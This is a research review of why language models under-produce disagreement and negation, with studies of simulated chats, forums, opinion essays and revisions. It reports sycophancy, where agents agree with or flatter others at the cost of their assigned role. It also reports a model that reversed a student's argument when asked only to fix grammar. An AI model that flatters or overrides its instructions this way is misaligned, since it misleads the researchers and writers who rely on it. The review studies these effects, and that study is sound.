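# Why language models under-produce disagreement and negation, and what this does to simulated deliberation

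## How people disagree, and how disagreement is measured in text

A simulated deliberation is a discussion among language models that stands in for a discussion among people. Each participant is an agent, one instance of a model playing one person. The researcher wants to learn how a real group would discuss a question and what it would decide. Researchers and planners have simulated political debates, negotiations and citizens' assemblies this way. Several studies report that the simulated participants oppose one another less than people do. Opposition can appear in people's words, in their conversational moves or in their final positions. A short invented conversation helps to distinguish these levels.

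Ruth and Omar sit on a town council. Ruth says a new library is "not a cost but an investment". Omar answers, "Yes, but who pays?" Ruth says the county will cover half. Omar replies, "It won't. It turned us down last year." After ten more minutes of discussion, Ruth votes for the library and Omar votes against it.

Disagreement in this conversation can be measured in its words, its moves and its outcome. The conversation contains two negations, "not" and "won't". A negation is a grammatical denial with a word such as "not", "no" or "never", whether or not the speaker is contradicting anyone. Omar makes two disagreement moves, which are turns that reject, dispute or correct what another participant has said. "Yes, but who pays?" counts as one, even though it starts with "yes" and contains no negation. The two speakers still differ when they vote, and each has kept the same stance, meaning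 the side a speaker takes on a question and how strongly.

Ruth's opening line, by contrast, contains a negation but contradicts nobody, because nobody had called the library a cost. This pattern, "not X but Y", is called contrastive negation, and it can fill a text with "not" without adding any conflict. People's moves in a discussion can also differ from the outcome. Omar could object to everything and then vote yes because he is tired, and two people who seem to agree for an hour can still vote on opposite sides. A simulation may therefore match people on one level and be very inaccurate on another.

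### Why people soften disagreement

Conversation analysts study recordings of ordinary talk turn by turn. Harvey Sacks, who founded the field, described a "preference for agreement" in conversation, and in 1984 Anita Pomerantz showed how it works in replies to assessments, such as "that was a good film". People tend to agree immediately and plainly, but to disagree late, after a pause, a "well" or some partial agreement, and often with a reason. "Preference" refers to this regular difference in form, not to what the speaker privately wants. Pomerantz also found an exception when people criticize themselves ("I'm hopeless at this"). The expected reply is then a disagreement, such as "no, you're not", which is friendly but full of negation.

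*Disagreement*, a reference entry from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, describes speakers' habit of avoiding direct opposition and making small adjustments until they agree, without ever stating their disagreement openly. Disagreements settled this way are hard to study from transcripts because they may leave hardly any trace in the text.

Politeness theory suggests why people soften disagreement. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) compared Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal and English, and built a general model of how speakers protect one another's "face", roughly their public self-image. Positive face is the wish for others' approval. *Social interaction and face*, an eLanguages teaching unit on the theory, lists contradictions and disagreements among the acts that threaten it. One way to reduce this threat, according to the theory, is token agreement, where the speaker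 appears to agree before objecting, as Omar does with "Yes, but".

People can disagree without using any words that mark disagreement. Schumann and Oswald (2024), in *Pragmatic perspectives on disagreement*, imagine a brother and sister choosing a restaurant for their father's birthday. The sister can reject her brother's suggestion with "I disagree, we should not go there", which any word list would catch. She can also say, "Do you even know our father?", which has no negation and no connective such as "but" or "whereas". Her brother then has to infer from context that she is rejecting the idea, and why. An experiment by Schumann suggests that people are fairly good at such inferences, since participants noticed disagreement even when a speaker conveyed it only by misrepresenting the other side's position.

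The preference for agreement also weakens once an argument is under way. Kotthoff (1993), in *Disagreement and concession in disputes*, analysed German and Anglo-American disputes and found that after open dissent has appeared, participants expect one another to defend their positions. Speakers then hesitate before conceding instead of before disagreeing. They move towards a concession step by step, and a person who changes sides without preparation can look unable to defend an opinion. Angouri and Locher (2012), in *Theorising disagreement*, point out that disagreement is an expected part of decision-making and problem-solving talk, and that communities differ in how they value and express it. The right human baseline for a simulated debate is therefore a human debate, since small talk would set the expected level of conflict too low. An agent that gives way at the first objection would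 break the norms of a dispute, even if it sounded polite.

### What dissent does for a group

A group that loses its disagreements may also lose information. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested this by asking groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. On the full set of facts, candidate C was clearly the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each member received only a partial sheet, on which the rivals had four good points and two bad ones and C had three good and three bad, because the researchers had divided most of C's strengths among the three members. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the group can discover the best option only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. In pretests, 87% of students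 who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw one partial sheet.

Of the 28 groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite, two (7%) chose C, the right candidate. When members started with different wrong favourites, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C, and when one of the dissenters favoured C from the start, 26 of 42 (62%) did. The groups with different wrong favourites did better than the unanimous groups even though none of their members started with the right answer. Their disagreement seems to have kept them talking. Discussions averaged about 26 minutes across all the groups with dissent, compared with 15 in the groups that agreed from the start, and members brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. In one group that agreed from the start, members mentioned no facts and just told one another whom they preferred, then chose that candidate.

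The gap between 7% and 26% is limited evidence, because it rests on 14 successful groups and only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = .044). Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced this kind of experiment in 1985, found no benefit from conflict. In their study, 12% of groups with opposing factions succeeded, compared with 24% of those without. This may be partly because they tried to create factions indirectly, through the facts they handed out, which worked imperfectly. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked every student for a preference first, then used those preferences to form the groups, which makes theirs the better test of dissent itself.

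Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, has long argued that dissent also changes how individuals think. Nemeth's theory is that a dissenting majority draws people towards its own view of a problem, while a dissenting minority prompts them to consider it from several sides. Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues (1990), in *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information*, played short word lists to 66 students and asked which category of words they noticed first. The order of the words made "fruits" the likely answer. The experimenters then told some students that one person in their group of four had noticed "birds" first, and told others that three had. Students who heard three reports of a lone dissenter recalled 60% of the words, compared with 39% for those who heard three reports of a majority and 48% for those who heard nothing about the others. A single report made no reliable difference,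 so the dissent had to be consistent to have an effect.

Remembering words is very different from deciding about a library, and nobody in this experiment argued for anything. Nemeth and colleagues also summarise work closer to problem solving, including a test in which people looked for figures hidden in drawings. Those who had met a minority view found correct answers that the minority had never proposed. *Minority Influence Theory*, a later overview of this research, makes the strong general claim that dissenters stimulate divergent and creative thought "even when they are wrong". The pilot experiment gives that claim some support in a setting where people had to decide together.

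It is less clear whether the dissenter has to be sincere. Reviews cited by Schulz-Hardt's team found that devil's advocacy, in which a group appoints someone to argue the other side, improves decisions, though the added structure may account for part of the gain. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argued that a role-played objection stimulates much less thought than a real one, because people can't argue properly with someone who is pretending.

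### Counting words, labelling moves, surveying opinions

Researchers use a different tool for each level. For words, they use dictionary counts. The best-known program is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which the psychologist James Pennebaker developed with colleagues. It contains word lists for many categories, including negations, and reports the percentage of a text's words in each. Ruth's "not a cost but an investment" has one negation in six words, a rate of about 17%. Omar's "Yes, but who pays?" raises an objection but contains no negation, so it scores zero, and Ruth appears to be the more contrary of the two.

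Dictionary counts take little computation and apply the same rules to texts of any length. But they count "no problem" and "why not?" as negation, and they miss objections phrased as questions without a negative word. If a speaker adds eighty words of courtesy to an objection, the rate of negation falls although the objection is still there. A low score is therefore rather weak evidence of how often a speaker disagrees, though it is good evidence about the speaker's vocabulary.

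To measure moves, someone has to read the turns and label them. Human coders use a manual that defines each label, and a second coder repeats part of the work as a check. In the pilot experiment, one coder coded 118 videotaped discussions, another independently coded 22 of them, and the two agreed on 87% of the statements. They were recording which facts each person mentioned, which is easier to judge than whether a remark counts as a disagreement.

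Raw agreement can overstate how reliable coders are when what they are coding is rare. If one turn in ten is a disagreement move, two coders who each applied that label to a random tenth of the turns would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the maximum possible improvement over chance. With 87% observed agreement, kappa would be (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.28, which most researchers would regard as poor. Many studies now use a language model to label the turns. This makes very large transcripts manageable, but the model's labels need the same check against human ones, especially for disagreement that speakers only imply.

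To measure outcomes, researchers ask participants for their opinions before and after the discussion. A study has to report the spread of opinion or the number of people who changed sides as well as the average, because on a scale from 1 to 5, a group split evenly between 1s and 5s has the same average as a group in which everyone answers 3. Answers can also depend on whether people give them in private. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth and Joel Wachtler, participants discussed compensation for an injury with one person who held out for a minority view. Nobody lowered their figure during the discussion, but their private judgments afterwards had moved substantially, a change that a show of hands would have missed.

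### How a simulated deliberation runs

Researchers usually write a persona prompt for each agent, an instruction telling it whom to play. The prompt may be a line of demographics ("a 58-year-old farmer"), a set of opinions taken from a survey, or a full biography. Many studies then ask each agent for its opinion before the discussion begins.

A program runs the discussion as a loop. It sends the first agent its persona prompt and the topic, and the model returns a turn of text. The program adds that turn to a shared transcript, then sends the transcript to the next agent along with that agent's persona prompt. A round ends when every agent has spoken. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the agents agree, the program asks each agent for a final vote or a second set of survey answers. Some designs add a moderator, let agents choose when to speak, or show them how the others are voting.

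In many simulations, one model plays every participant. The participants differ only in their persona prompts and in what the program lets them see, whereas people would bring their own life experiences to the meeting. Agents can influence one another only through the transcript, which allows a test that would be awkward to run with people. In a peer-hidden control, the researcher repeats the simulation with each agent unable to see the others' messages. If opinions shift just as much, the exchange of arguments did not cause the shift.

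Sycophancy is one suspected cause of missing disagreement. It is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person or agent it is answering, at the expense of accuracy or its assigned role. Training that rewards replies people like can encourage it. Sycophancy differs from politeness in that a polite opponent of the library may say "I see the appeal, but" and still vote against it, while a sycophantic agent in the same role starts supporting the library because the previous speaker praised it. The wording of a single turn may not be enough to tell the two apart, so it helps to know what the agent was supposed to believe and how it voted.

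Agreement at the end of a discussion is weak evidence of over-convergence by itself, since people persuade one another and also give in. Simulated groups over-converge when they reach agreement more often than the human groups they represent. The clearest sign is a higher rate of full consensus, where every member of a group ends with the same answer. Both kinds of group need the same instructions for this comparison. In the pilot experiment, the researchers required the students to make a unanimous choice, so we can't tell from their final agreement how readily they would have agreed without that requirement.

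## Chatroom simulations: counting disagreement and negation words

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, counted words in 4,400 simulated group chats. The eight models they used were GPT-4o, o3 and InstructGPT from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta, and two models from DeepSeek. They compared 178,824 utterances by these models with 319,816 from chats between people. The models used significantly fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did.

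Most chats had between two and eight agents. For each model and group size, the researchers used 50 topics. The model invented ten of them, another ten were sets of three random keywords (such as "Telephone, Google, Human"), and thirty were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance. Half the chats used persona prompts written by the model, and half used short character sketches written by people. The agents spoke in a fixed order, two or three sentences at a time. They were instructed to stay silent if a contribution would be repetitive or irrelevant.

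In one chat that the paper prints in full, o3 plays five people discussing whether scientists should revive extinct species by cloning. A schoolteacher opens by saying she would rather protect the animals that still exist, and the other four agree. By turn 15 all five support a small pilot project that would help endangered turtles. They spend the second half of the chat planning a volunteer day, with a water tank, a first-aid tent and a salsa playlist. Nobody disputes anything the others say. The chat does contain negations, but some express enthusiasm, as when a retired receptionist "can't wait" to see the wetlands recover.

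The paper's text gives p < 0.0001 for the difference in disagreement and negation words, but no effect size. With this many utterances, a gap of just over a hundredth of a standard deviation would reach that level if every utterance were an independent observation. So the result is evidence that the models use these words less often, but not necessarily much less often. The sample is also uneven, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, must have supplied about a third of the model utterances. It was the only model used for groups of more than eight, and those chats were the longest.

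### Tone, repetition and group size

The other measures also point to a harmonious chatroom. VADER, a program that scores the positive and negative words in a text, rated the models' utterances as more positive than the human ones. Topics from the first seven turns continued to influence the rest of the chat more than they did among people. In one example, an agent mentioned a park and the others went on talking about it. Professionals such as teachers and engineers were also overrepresented, making up between 27% and 62% of the personas that the models wrote, compared with about 10% of the world's workers.

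The researchers measured repetition by comparing each utterance's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the embedding of the previous utterance. The models' utterances were more alike than people's, and most alike on the debate questions. This is limited evidence of agreement, because opposing statements can have very similar embeddings. "The town should build the library" and "The town shouldn't build the library" share a subject and nearly all their words. Two agents arguing opposite sides of one narrow question might therefore score higher on similarity than two friends who often change topics.

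Two of the eight, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. They were less positive than the other six, and o3's positivity did not differ detectably from that of the people in one of the two human datasets (p = 0.971). But o3 also produced the turtle chat, in which nobody disagreed, so a model can apparently come close to people in average tone without simulating any disagreement.

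With Llama 3.1 8B, Bian and colleagues also tested groups of 12, 16, 24 and 32 agents. The tone grew steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five members. They suggest that agents in larger groups reinforce one another's politeness. But larger groups also had longer chats. Chats with up to five agents stopped after 30 utterances, while those with more agents ran from 50 utterances for eight agents to 150 for 32. The extra length may have made the tone more positive. This is plausible because utterances in the researchers' data became more alike over the first 30 turns.

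### A comparison with small talk

The human chats came from two public datasets, PersonaChat and TopicalChat. For PersonaChat, paid online workers each received a five-sentence character description and chatted in pairs as those characters. For TopicalChat, pairs discussed short readings, such as fun facts and newspaper articles. The workers in both datasets had no position to defend and no decision to make. The human data are friendly conversations between two people, although Bian and colleagues contrast the models with the "argumentative nature of human group interactions".

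This mismatch could push the result in either direction. Human debates would be a fairer baseline for the thirty debate questions, and they probably contain more disagreement than these chats do, which would make the models look even more agreeable. But negation doesn't always signal disagreement. People getting to know each other say things like "I don't have any pets" and "No, I've never been there", which contradict nobody. Casual conversation also contains more negation than formal writing, so if the agents wrote formally, they would use fewer negations even if they disagreed just as often.

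Differences in length probably exaggerate the gap too. Bian and colleagues calculated the percentage of negations and other words separately for each utterance. "No, not really" contains two negations in three words, or 67%. In a 50-word turn, which is about as long as turns in the turtle chat can get, the same two negations would make up 4%. If the researchers averaged these percentages, a few very short human replies could raise the human figure considerably. Models tend to write fewer short turns than people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people and models play the same customers talking to a customer-service agent. They classed 29% of the people's turns as short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

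Fixed turn-taking would lower the count for the larger groups. If someone contradicts an agent in a group of five, the agent may have to wait for three others to speak before it can answer, which prevents a quick exchange like "It won't" and "It will." Two-person chats alternate anyway, so the rule matters little there. The instruction to avoid repetition could raise or lower the count, because it discourages agents from repeating both objections and support.

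Bian and colleagues describe the setting as "tension-free". With nothing to win or lose, agents have little reason to resist one another. The human workers also had little at stake, so this probably doesn't explain why the agents and humans differed. But the low stakes make the chats a poor guide to how agents would behave in a negotiation or before a binding vote.

A model's use of negation also depends on its conversation partner. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT. When a message contained a negation, the chance that the reply also contained one rose above the replier's usual rate by 21 percentage points for ChatGPT and 8 for its users. The increase was about zero in two collections of conversations between people. These were older models acting as assistants, and part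 of the effect may come from questions that need a negative answer. But if agents in a chatroom copy one another like this, a friendly opening with few negations could keep the count low for the rest of the chat.

### Comparisons with online forums

Reddit threads are a better human baseline than paid small talk, since people join them by choice and often argue. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) took 120 threads from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.2 agents continue discussions of the same posts. The agents' comments were more positive, less toxic and more alike than the human ones, with an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.23 for people. Personas based on real users' writing styles reduced the agents' similarity to 0.46. The main findings on tone and similarity therefore hold for a newer model and a livelier human baseline. However,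 the researchers did not count disagreements, and less toxic threads can still contain as much disagreement.

In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell AI-generated Reddit conversations from real ones, and they often commented that the AI users agreed with one another too much. The prompts had asked the models to behave like Reddit users but hadn't given them personas or opinions to defend.

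Agents sometimes object to one another without a researcher's script. *MoltNet* (2026) covers a month of activity by 148,000 agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. The agents objected when others broke a community's norms, and hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies. But they rarely escalated a conflict and usually disengaged. An objection that nobody pursues would count as a disagreement move, but it may have little effect on what a group decides.

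### Labelling moves instead of words

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people in the same conversations about teaching, emotional support and persuasion. At each turn by the teacher, supporter or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version from the conversation so far. These versions were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a "grounding act", a move that helps speakers make sure they understand each other. For example, when a student described being the leader of the class, the human teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and remarked on the responsibility.

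Shaikh and colleagues found a shortage of checking, which is different from a shortage of disagreement. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I understand", none of which rejects what someone has said. Acknowledgments, which sound cooperative, fell by 83%. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a later study of real conversations with assistants, also found that assistants seldom asked for clarification. Their users often had to correct misunderstandings or rephrase requests, which people did much less often when talking to other people.

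Rejecting a false assumption is closer to disagreement. The question "Why did the county cancel its library grant?" assumes that there was a grant, and a good answer should correct this if there wasn't one. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected such assumptions 84% of the time, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. The rates differ widely between models, but without a human comparison we can't tell whether models reject false assumptions less often than people do.

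*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations with transcripts of real meetings and debates. For each of 300 passages from the transcripts, models received the preceding 30 turns and a summary of what came earlier, then wrote the next 30. Another model, o4-mini, labelled ten kinds of behaviour in the human and simulated versions. One label was "persistent disagreement", for turns that keep rejecting others' positions despite a consensus or supporting evidence.

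When GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time, it produced no persistent disagreement in five of the six collections of transcripts, where people produced only about 11 cases in 7,500 turns. In the sixth collection, of Oxford-style debates, GPT-4.1 averaged 1.40 cases per 30 turns, compared with 0.34 for people. The debate format alone doesn't explain the difference, because one of the other five collections also consisted of debates. GPT-4.1's simulated discussions contained no detected misunderstandings, which removes a common reason for people to correct one another.

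The choice of judge makes these counts uncertain. In a check on 1,080 turns, human readers marked an average of 4.4 as persistent disagreement. The o4-mini judge found 2, GPT-5.1 found none and Claude Opus 4 found 32. The label also leaves out most ordinary objections, because it applies only when a speaker keeps resisting after the others have agreed or produced evidence. In the library conversation, Omar's "It won't. It turned us down last year" would probably not count.

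### Simulated users who object too much

Models can also play the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. In a small extra test on 25 long conversations, Kamoi and colleagues found 0.92 cases of persistent disagreement per 30-turn continuation from real users and 0.20 from users played by GPT-4.1. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 models with 451 people in the customer-service conversations and found that the models were similarly unconfrontational. GPT-4o used polite language in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and was more than twice as likely as people to try a different approach. Models were also less accusatory. But the researchers identified these reactions by matching words and phrases across all turns, so they can't tell how often a customer was reacting to a mistake.

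Some newer models object more often than people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) selected WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had five models write the user's next message. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, also judged all the messages, real and simulated. A message counted as pushback if it doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's original position.

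| Who wrote the user's reply | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude models replied to a smaller sample of about 200 conversations, in which real users' rates were similar to those in the table. Four of the five models pushed back more often than real users. Luna objected equally often whether the assistant had challenged the user or agreed with them, but its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant had endorsed a claim, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if a model judged the claim correct and 58% if the model judged it incorrect. For real users, the figures were 7% and 12%.

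As a result, Luna sometimes argued against the person it was playing. In one conversation, a user claimed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, writing as that user, explained why it was wrong. Luna's reply would count as a disagreement move, but in a simulated debate it would mean a participant had abandoned its assigned stance.

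Huang's results may not apply to ordinary conversations, because the method selected unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of real users pushed back. GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own messages along with the others, and it found fewer than half of the disagreements in a separate public dataset. The contrast with the GPT-4.1 result may mean that newer models are more willing to object, but it may also arise because Huang counted any expression of doubt, while Kamoi and colleagues counted only repeated resistance.

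## Opinion essays and other writing: when models negate less and when they negate more

The writer of an opinion essay has no other participant to contradict or give way to. If models still take milder positions than people in these essays, being in a conversation can't be the only reason simulated participants seem so agreeable. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), Kim, Chang and colleagues compared models with people using essays from Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ran until 2018 and invited several writers to answer the same question. They collected 1,039 of these essays from 195 debates, with a median length of 352 words, and gave the same questions to five models from different companies: GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

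In 97 of the debates, the question had two clear sides. A judge model labelled each essay's stance on a five-point scale, from strong opposition to strong support.

| Stance on the proposition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| Opposes it | 43.1% | 34.5% |
| Neutral | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| Takes either side strongly | 76.1% | 63.4% |

The models wrote neutral essays only slightly more often than people did. The difference was larger for essays that took a side weakly, which made up 27% of the models' essays and 17% of people's (calculated by subtracting the neutral and strong essays from the total).

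The lower rate of opposition is harder to interpret because it depends on how the editors worded the question. If they ask whether a town should keep its old library instead of whether it should build a new one, supporters and opponents swap places. The strength of a stance doesn't depend on the wording in this way, so it is better evidence of mildness. But to check the judge, one researcher labelled only 20 essays, and chose the same label as the judge for 14.

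The newspaper's writers also probably took stronger positions than average citizens would, because editors of a debate feature tend to look for contributors who disagree and have something definite to say. The human figures are therefore a reasonable baseline for a simulated debate between advocates, but probably too high for a citizens' assembly.

### How varied the arguments are

Kim and colleagues also counted the different arguments each group produced. The judge model reduced every essay to one main argument, then compared each pair of arguments within a debate and labelled the pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. An argument counts as unique if it is neither equivalent to nor strongly overlapping with any other argument in its own group. Two researchers checked 100 pairs, and the judge agreed with each of them on 93% for the yes-or-no question of whether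 the two arguments substantially overlapped.

An argument is more likely to have a match in a larger group, so the researchers calculated the unique rate for samples of equal size, usually five. Suppose nine people answer a question and two of them make the same argument. If a random sample of five includes one of the pair, the other has a 4 in 8 chance of being included too, so each of their arguments counts as half unique. If the other seven arguments are all different, the unique rate is (7 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 9, or 89%. In general, for an argument with *d* matches in a group of *n*, the chance of finding no match in a sample of *m* is C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The unique rate is the average of these chances.

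By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. Each model wrote several essays per question, but the researchers picked one representative argument for each model. The 3.4% therefore means that the five models' typical answers were nearly always the same, but it doesn't measure how much any one model repeats itself.

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility, which concedes something to both sides. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others called for better education about hand washing, blamed advertisers for the obsession, or defended religious purification rituals. Across all the debates, 77% of the models' arguments matched something a human writer had said, so the models mostly chose from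 a small part of the human range. A simulated group with this habit would lose the arguments that only one person would make. In the pilot experiment, groups needed that kind of contribution to find the best candidate.

The result also held for 61 forums in the Boston Review, where the human essays are about three times as long. In these forums, 78.6% of human arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of model arguments. The gap remained in the six most recent forums, which is evidence against models just repeating debates they had memorised in training.

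The researchers then asked each model for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible. Support for the proposition fell to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure. The request had much less effect on the strength of the essays' positions, and 66.4% still took a strong stance. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, but a typical model still found only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The five models' combined answers included 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but 68% of those that only one person had made. Roughly half of the arguments the models gave in response to this request matched nothing in the human essays. These may still be good arguments, since five or so invited writers can't cover every argument on a subject.

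In a third condition, which resembled a persona prompt, the model received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and had to write as that person. Kim and colleagues looked at the supporting reasons in 16 debates where several people had made the same main argument. Among the human writers, 41.0% of the reasons were unique. When one model wrote as each of several people in turn, an average of 18.4% were unique. Two agents with different biographies may therefore give much the same reasons for a position, even if the researcher has assigned the position correctly. The models' reasons also tended to be more general. People wrote about Hurricane Sandy or bicycle lanes separated from traffic, while models more often appealed to "research" or the need for a "global framework".

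### Stance markers and neutral essays

Linguists also study stance through the words that express it, such as hedges ("perhaps"), boosters ("clearly"), attitude markers ("unfortunately") and the writer's use of "I". *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) compared essays by British undergraduates with ChatGPT essays on the same topics. The ChatGPT essays contained significantly fewer stance expressions, used a narrower range of them, and gave a much weaker sense of an author. *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), an earlier study by the same two linguists, found fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers. It appeared in July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, so at least the earlier result describes an older model.

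Fewer stance markers don't necessarily mean a weaker stance. "The plan will fail" takes a clear position without a hedge, a booster or "I". Hedges soften claims and boosters strengthen them, so an essay with fewer of both could sound either firmer or less sure. These studies are good evidence that ChatGPT wrote impersonally, but the whole-essay labels from Kim and colleagues are better evidence of how firmly models take sides.

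People who let a model write for them may also take a clear position less often. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, and about half of those had it generate a substantial part of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among these heavy users than among people without a model.

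The model may not have caused all of this increase, because participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm view about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them. Participants who used the model only for information or advice, or not at all, wrote essays much closer to those of the control group.

In a second test, the researchers compared human and model revisions of the same essays. Three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using the comments human experts had given the students. The students' own revisions changed their essays' meaning in small and varied ways. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and tended to make the essays more favourable to self-driving cars.

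Sometimes a model changed the argument when the researchers had asked it only to correct grammar. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America might not be ready for the cars. Claude Haiku's version said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason. Counting negations would not reveal the change, because both sentences contain the same number.

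### Fewer negations in word play, more in scientific prose

Studies that directly count negation disagree about whether models use more or less of it than people do. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2026), in *Making Sense of “Cozy Chaos”*, found that models used far less in a test of linguistic creativity. They compared 24 models with 24 university students who spoke English as a foreign language. The tasks called for short phrases rather than stories. Participants completed "a sea of...", invented names for small angry dogs, and described the kind of people who demand to speak to the manager. The models' average negation score in LIWC, a word-counting program, was 4.33, compared with 36.33 for the students.

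The table of scores has no unit, so it's unclear whether the researchers adjusted for length. The models' score for long words is printed as 6,354.96, which is too high for a percentage and also too high for a word count, since each participant gave only 48 short answers. But LIWC normally reports percentages to two decimal places, and the scores make sense as percentages if the decimal points are missing. In that case, negations made up 0.04% of the models' words and 0.36% of the students', and the comparison does adjust for length.

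If each participant wrote about 150 words in total, the averages imply that all 24 models together used one or two negations and the students together used about 13, so the difference would come from very few words. The students' negations also had little to do with disagreement. One student described "childish" as "not fully developed", which defines a word without contradicting anyone.

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found the opposite in academic prose. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve 3,000 paragraphs from computational linguistics papers written before ChatGPT's release, with requests such as "Please polish the following text". The revised versions tended to contain more negations. Miletić and Falk estimated this with a statistical model that included 23 other features, such as word length and punctuation, so the result describes how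 negation helps to tell the two versions apart after accounting for those features, which is slightly different from a simple count. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old.

Genre probably explains part of the conflict. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 grammatical features in texts by seven open models and by people. The models differed from people in all five genres, but the gap was far larger in spoken conversation than in how-to articles. The models' conversations were also less "involved" than real ones. Involvement is a standard scale in linguistics that counts contractions, "you" and "not" as signs of everyday talk. A model that writes every genre somewhat formally could therefore use too few negations in conversation without using too few in a scientific paper. This would fit the low counts in the chatroom simulations.

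A text can be negative in tone without using negation, as in "This plan will bankrupt the town", so the following figures on tone don't measure negation. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had several open models improve argumentative texts, including versions of the same essays about self-driving cars. The models made the English texts less positive, though still positive overall, and the German texts more positive. For the Llama model that they studied most closely, the average English score fell only from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. Abdulhai and colleagues, using other models and a different word list, found that general revisions increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. Increasing both can move an overall tone score in either direction.

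### "Not X but Y"

Many readers associate AI writing with contrastive negation, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", an example from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026). Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting one's own words for effect. Boggia counted three forms of the pattern ("not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y") in texts by people and by three sizes of Claude. The prompts specified a genre and did not mention the pattern.

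| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Claude models, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Only the differences for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither would remain so after correcting for the seven genres tested. Boggia calls them suggestive. In speeches, the two larger models used the pattern much more than people did, but the smallest used it at the human rate. The human texts were also an odd match for some genres. The speeches came from figures such as Lincoln and Jefferson, and the argumentative prose all came from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The study therefore gives some evidence that models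 overuse contrastive negation in speeches, but not that they overuse it in every genre.

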